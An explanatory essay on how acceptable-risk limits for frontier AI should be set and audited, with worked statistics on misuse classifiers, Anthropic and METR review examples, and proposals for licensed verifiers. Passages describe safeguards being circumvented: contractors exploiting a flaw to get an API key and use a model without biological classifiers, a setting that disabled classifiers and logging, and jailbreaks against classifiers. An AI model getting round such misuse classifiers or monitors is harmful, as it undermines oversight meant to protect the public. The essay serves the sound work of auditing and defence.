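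Few experts understand both AI and a specialist field such as virology, so some researchers have used language models to estimate risk instead. These estimates can be consistent and plausible, but nobody has shown that they are accurate. Using AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI systems are is also somewhat circular.

An easier improvement is to keep a list of each model's assumptions, with the evidence for each. The developer could then review the affected assumptions when a new attack campaign or a much more capable AI system appears, without waiting for a scheduled update.

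### Proposed numbers

Few people have proposed numerical limits for AI, and the figures in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* are only illustrations. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, but they don't set explicit red lines. Koessler and colleagues don't propose a figure either, though they collect limits from other industries that could serve as starting points.

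| Field | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI (fictional example) | $500 million in damage | Below 1% a year |
| AI (illustration) | A language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | At most 10% a year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
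| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The British and Swiss figures for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. They cover different activities, but the gap is still a good reason not to copy a number from another industry and call it the norm. The figure for critical infrastructure looks very permissive, because a 10% chance each year means a 65% chance of at least one such attack in ten years.

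A limit must also specify whether it covers one model, one company or the whole industry. If ten developers each stay just under a 1% annual chance of causing $500 million in damage, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes that much damage is nearly 10% a year. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. No single company can decide how to divide that total among developers, which is one practical reason to give the job to a public body.

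### Who should set the limit

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, object on principle to developers setting the limit. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy technologists should only quantify the risk, and representatives of the public should decide how much of it to accept. Starr did recommend an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, but he based it on the risks people accept in everyday life.

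Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how developers use safety cases. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework described using a safety case to set the target for how strong safeguards should be. They argue that a safety case should show that a system meets a threshold, and that the threshold has to come from somewhere else. This seems right, because a developer that takes its target from its own argument about safeguards has no independent limit to test that argument against.

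Much of their paper is about military uses of AI, and they regard existential risk from AI as speculative. Their point about who should decide doesn't depend on that focus or that view. Koessler and colleagues, who take extreme risks more seriously, also call regulators the most legitimate actors to set the limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* agrees, but because regulators haven't set a limit, it asks developers to publish their own tolerances in the meantime and to consult the public.

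Khlaaf and Myers West could fairly reply that this still leaves technologists deciding how many deaths are acceptable. But a published figure would at least make that decision visible and let the public dispute it. The main danger is that one company's figure could become the industry's standard before any government has considered it.

Experts are also broadly uncomfortable with companies setting thresholds alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 people in autumn 2024, using a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Having companies alone set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of 98 statements, while having governments alone set them scored −0.42. Most respondents wanted several groups involved, and they strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process.

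Respondents from outside the private sector mildly favoured deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (0.70), while those in the private sector were almost neutral (−0.08). The answers may partly reflect the wording. The survey defined a capability threshold as including "adequate mitigations", so the question already mixed two of the layers that respondents were asked to connect. Schuett and colleagues warn that other people use the term for capabilities alone.

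Koessler and colleagues describe a split in knowledge that suggests a way to divide the work. A public body could set the outcome threshold and estimate how many people are likely to attempt an attack, since governments have the relevant intelligence. Developers could estimate how much their models help attackers and how much their safeguards prevent. At a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues, some participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them. Participants also warned that an organisation shouldn't audit a model it had been paid to help with.

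A public body would face pressure too. Workshop participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of many independent models. But they noted that governments with an interest in low estimates had been able to influence it, and that AI developers would have similar reasons to try to influence an equivalent body for AI.

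## What auditors check now and what they would check

Someone outside the company has to check whether a model stays within the limit on risk, whoever sets that limit. A procedural audit checks whether the company followed its framework, while a substantive audit checks whether the evidence shows that the risk is within the outcome threshold. Companies have agreed to more procedural than substantive auditing, although outside reviewers have begun to look at the evidence too.

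### Anthropic's two reviews

Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review is to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result, and Anthropic's public log of updates up to May 2026 doesn't mention one.

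Such an audit might find lapses like those in an internal review that Anthropic described in October 2024. The company had finished some evaluations three days late, replaced an autonomy test specified in its policy without updating the policy, and left basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, out of some tests. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety buffer that the policy called for. The delay hardly matters, but leaving out techniques that attackers would use can make a model look weaker than it is, so checking procedure can expose weak evidence about risk. Anthropic itself made the substantive judgement that all of these lapses posed minimal risk.

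The policy also provides for external review of the Risk Reports. Reviewers receive an almost unredacted copy and comment publicly on whether the information is sufficient, how strong the reasoning is, where they disagree, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also assess whether the redactions were reasonable. This is much closer to a substantive audit, but it is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits so much that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but The Next Web reported in August that the Trust had not done so. GovAI criticises the narrow conditions and notes that Anthropic otherwise judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

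METR has published several reviews anyway. The first was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which it saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. It later reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and the sections on automated research in both of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports. The latest review appeared on 5 November, 83 days after the report it covered. For compulsory reviews, Anthropic will ask for comments within 30 days, and it hopes eventually to receive them before its board considers the report.

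Reviewers' access improved in October, before METR published its November review. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

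### The EU's rules and recent research

The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to assess, at least once a year, whether they followed their own frameworks (adherence) and whether those frameworks are good enough (adequacy). These are the right questions, but the companies answer both themselves.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Signatories are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. These tests, however, cover only part of the argument that a model's risk is acceptable. The AI Office is the outside body best placed to examine the rest, because it receives the full justification.

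Researchers have proposed audits that go further than current ones. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, examine how an outsider could check whether a company follows its framework. They think such reviews would improve compliance and reassure the public, but would also cost money and create security risks. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims using non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that would remain reliable even if a company tried to deceive the auditor.

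### Signatures and stock

Financial auditors have long distinguished between tests of controls and substantive procedures. A test of controls checks whether a company's protections against error and fraud worked. A substantive procedure looks for errors in the accounts themselves.

Suppose a company requires two managers to sign every large invoice. An auditor can test this control by pulling 60 invoices and checking that each has two signatures. If the auditor instead asks the suppliers whether the purchases took place, or counts the goods in the warehouse, that is a substantive procedure.

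Under International Standard on Auditing 330, good results on tests of controls can reduce the substantive work, but the auditor must still carry out substantive procedures for every material class of transactions. The standard's reasons are that auditors may not identify every risk and that internal controls have inherent limits, including that managers can override them. For example, two managers might both sign for goods that don't exist.

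Both reasons apply to AI. A developer may overlook a route of attack, or a classifier may work well on every request it checks while a setting keeps other requests from reaching it.

### Why auditors can't count catastrophes

An AI auditor can test controls in much the same way as a financial auditor, but usually has nothing like a warehouse to inspect. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p after a clean record:

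p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For the hypothetical developer's limit of 0.1 added attacks a year, this gives the same 30-year wait as the earlier calculation. With 200 attempts a year, an auditor would have to see 6,000 attempts fail in a row, even if nobody could succeed without the model.

Even a large sample with no detected misuse gives limited evidence about the misuse rate. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's contractor platforms without the biological classifiers, and a later review found no clearly concerning misuse. If the review missed nothing and the contractors were a random sample of users, the share of users who would misuse the model could still be as high as 3 in 50,000. In a product with 100 million users, that would be 6,000 people. If the review could detect only half of all misusers, the upper bound would double.

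The trials also have to be independent. Ten thousand requests that all use the same jailbreak are closer to one trial than to ten thousand, because a classifier that detects the jailbreak once will probably detect it again. Auditors can therefore check how a classifier performs on a defined set of requests by counting results, but they have to judge an argument to decide whether a catastrophe is unlikely enough.

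### One classifier, four questions

The classifier in the invented example is supposed to block 95% of the uplift and so reduce added attacks from 1.8 a year to 0.09. An auditor could examine it in four layers:

| Question | Evidence | Expertise and access | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it running? | Settings history, logs, and test requests sent through every route to the model | Software auditors with access to live systems | "Ran on all traffic except one platform in March" |
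| Does it perform as stated? | New test requests and red-teaming | Jailbreak specialists and biologists, with access to the classifier and the unguarded model | "This version blocked 95% of uplift in our tests" |
| Does that performance support the sufficiency claim? | The risk model, and evidence for its figures on attempts, uplift and damage | Weapons experts, risk analysts and people with intelligence on attackers, with access to staff and the full safety argument | "Controls met, sufficiency not shown" |
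| Is the outcome threshold defensible? | How the company chose the limit, whom it consulted, and what the law and other industries allow | Lawyers, ethicists and representatives of the public, who need little secret information | "No probability stated, so the limit is incomplete" |

### Was it running?

An auditor who sampled the logs of Anthropic's main products in late 2025 would presumably have found the biological classifiers running. On the contractor platforms, however, one setting had turned off both the classifiers and the logging. To find this gap, the auditor would have had to start with a list of every route by which people could reach the models, then compare the traffic on each route with the number of requests the classifiers had processed. That comparison would have exposed a platform with millions of exchanges and no classifier records.

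Even a complete list covers only the routes the company knows about. The Next Web describes a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use for about two weeks with no biological classifiers blocking them. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. An auditor would need to attempt this kind of break-in as well as inspect the official routes.

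### Does it perform as stated?

Published performance figures need careful reading. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a monitor that prompts Claude to assess each conversation after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

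These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may miss some harmful conversations. If the stronger classifier caught 80% of them and the new monitor flagged 78% of those, the monitor would catch at least 62% of all harmful conversations. It could catch up to 82% if it also found everything the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues report that the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so it does find some of these conversations.

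The false-positive rate matters too. If 1,000 out of 10 million conversations were harmful, a monitor that caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest would find 780 harmful conversations and raise about 100,000 false alarms. An auditor would have to check whether staff could find the real cases in time. The monitor gives each conversation a priority score for human review, which should help staff find them sooner.

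Auditors also need a large enough sample. The developer in the invented example must block at least 94.4% of the uplift to stay within its limit. Suppose every test request represents the same amount of uplift, and the classifier blocks 950 out of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%, so the auditor can't be confident that the classifier is good enough. If the same proportion were blocked, the auditor would need roughly 6,000 requests to bring the lower end up to 94.4%.

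The result applies only to the version the auditor tested. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful ones. The change probably helped biologists, but an auditor would have to repeat the test before vouching for the new version.

Companies can do much of this testing themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated red-teaming system, which the company compared with bug bounties that paid outsiders to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic concluded that the system had matched or exceeded the outsiders' collective findings, which was its goal. An auditor could use this system, but should also try attacks that Anthropic didn't choose.

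### Does that performance support the sufficiency claim?

Suppose the classifier ran on all traffic and blocked 95% of the uplift. The developer also assumed 200 attempts to get its figure of 0.09 added attacks a year. The auditor finds that the 200 came from one internal estimate, while outside experts suggest anything from 100 to 2,000. With the experts' range, the model would add between 0.045 and 0.9 attacks a year, which could be below or above the limit.

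The auditor should report "controls met, sufficiency not shown". This finding doesn't mean the model is too dangerous. Financial auditors similarly issue an adverse opinion when accounts are seriously wrong, but disclaim an opinion when they can't get enough evidence to judge. The developer could respond with better evidence about attackers, a stronger classifier or tighter access.

METR reached a similar finding about Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, although it concerned a model's capabilities rather than a classifier's performance. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed but found the report's evidence inadequate to support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked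 the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an updated version of the review that accounted for expected changes to the report, still found the support inadequate.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Such evidence is reassuring, but it comes too late to justify the release.

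Auditors can do this work more easily if the company lays out its argument step by step. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, including one that the threat modelling is sufficient, and lists limitations separately. A reviewer can reject one claim and work out how that affects the conclusion.

A reviewer's conclusion about risk may also differ from their conclusion about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. An auditor who reported only one of these findings would have left out something important.

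### Is the outcome threshold defensible?

Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, an auditor should accept a job only if there are suitable criteria to measure against. Most published AI frameworks don't specify an acceptable probability of harm, so an auditor would have trouble using them to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. The auditor could still report on the first two questions, but would have to say that the company had not set a complete limit.

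If a company does set an outcome threshold, an auditor can check whether it specifies the severity, probability, period and baseline, whether the company loosened it shortly before a release, and whether it conflicts with the law. But an auditor has no special authority to decide that 0.1 attacks a year is acceptable. Financial auditors don't write the accounting standards they apply, and the case for a public body setting the limit is just as strong here.

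### The costs of a deeper audit

Two competent auditors should agree on whether a classifier was running, but they may well disagree on whether 200 attempts a year is a reasonable assumption. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had extensive access, but much of the non-public evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. The reviewers could have given a clearer answer by working through a checklist, but they would have been answering an easier question.

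Access also creates a disclosure problem. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

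Independence therefore matters more in a substantive audit. Anthropic's policy bars compulsory reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and excludes teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with companies like Anthropic. These rules are sensible, but they shrink an already small pool of people who understand both frontier models and weapons.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic also gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model extensive access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it to look for omissions and misrepresentations in a draft of the August report. The model took 24 minutes and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. This is a useful internal check, but a company's own model can't provide independent assurance about that company's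 models.

Liability also becomes harder to assign. If an auditor certifies that a classifier was running when it was off, a court can compare the certificate with the settings. If an auditor accepts an estimate of 0.09 attacks a year and an attack happens in the first year, the estimate may still have been right. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − e^(−0.09), or about 9%. At a rate of 0.9, it is about 59%. The attack is therefore evidence that the auditor was wrong, but a court would still have to decide whether the auditor's reasoning had been careless. Auditors who fear such lawsuits may go back to checking procedures, or qualify their findings so heavily that nobody can use them.

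### Licensed verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to develop better ways of achieving the outcomes. The government would oversee the regulators and could revoke their licences. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. As introduced, it would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

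The proposal would have public authorities set the outcome threshold and leave the technical work to specialists, whom governments have trouble hiring. It could also keep pace with AI better than a statute that lists particular controls. Some in the industry support parts of the idea. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, includes testing and auditing among five principles for legislation, along with evaluators embedded in the companies.

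The most obvious objection is that verifiers would compete for clients by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. A government could assign verifiers at random, pay them from a common levy, or repeat a sample of their audits. These measures would help, but repeating audits requires expertise that the scheme was supposed to save the government from needing.

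Private verifiers may also return to checking procedures. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, and made eight visits to its premises over ten years, all announced in advance. PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone that regulators had not approved. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifying body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test the products or examine business records, though it had to act on signs that something was wrong. An AI verifier with the same duties could approve a developer's classifier policy without testing the classifier.

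Legal protection for certified developers would make such a failure worse, because victims might lose their case against a developer because of a weak certificate. Legislators could limit the protection to developers whose verifier had examined the sufficiency claim and found it adequate. But the verifier would need to compare the risk with a limit, and SB 813's approach depends on the state, or the private bodies it designates, being willing to specify one.
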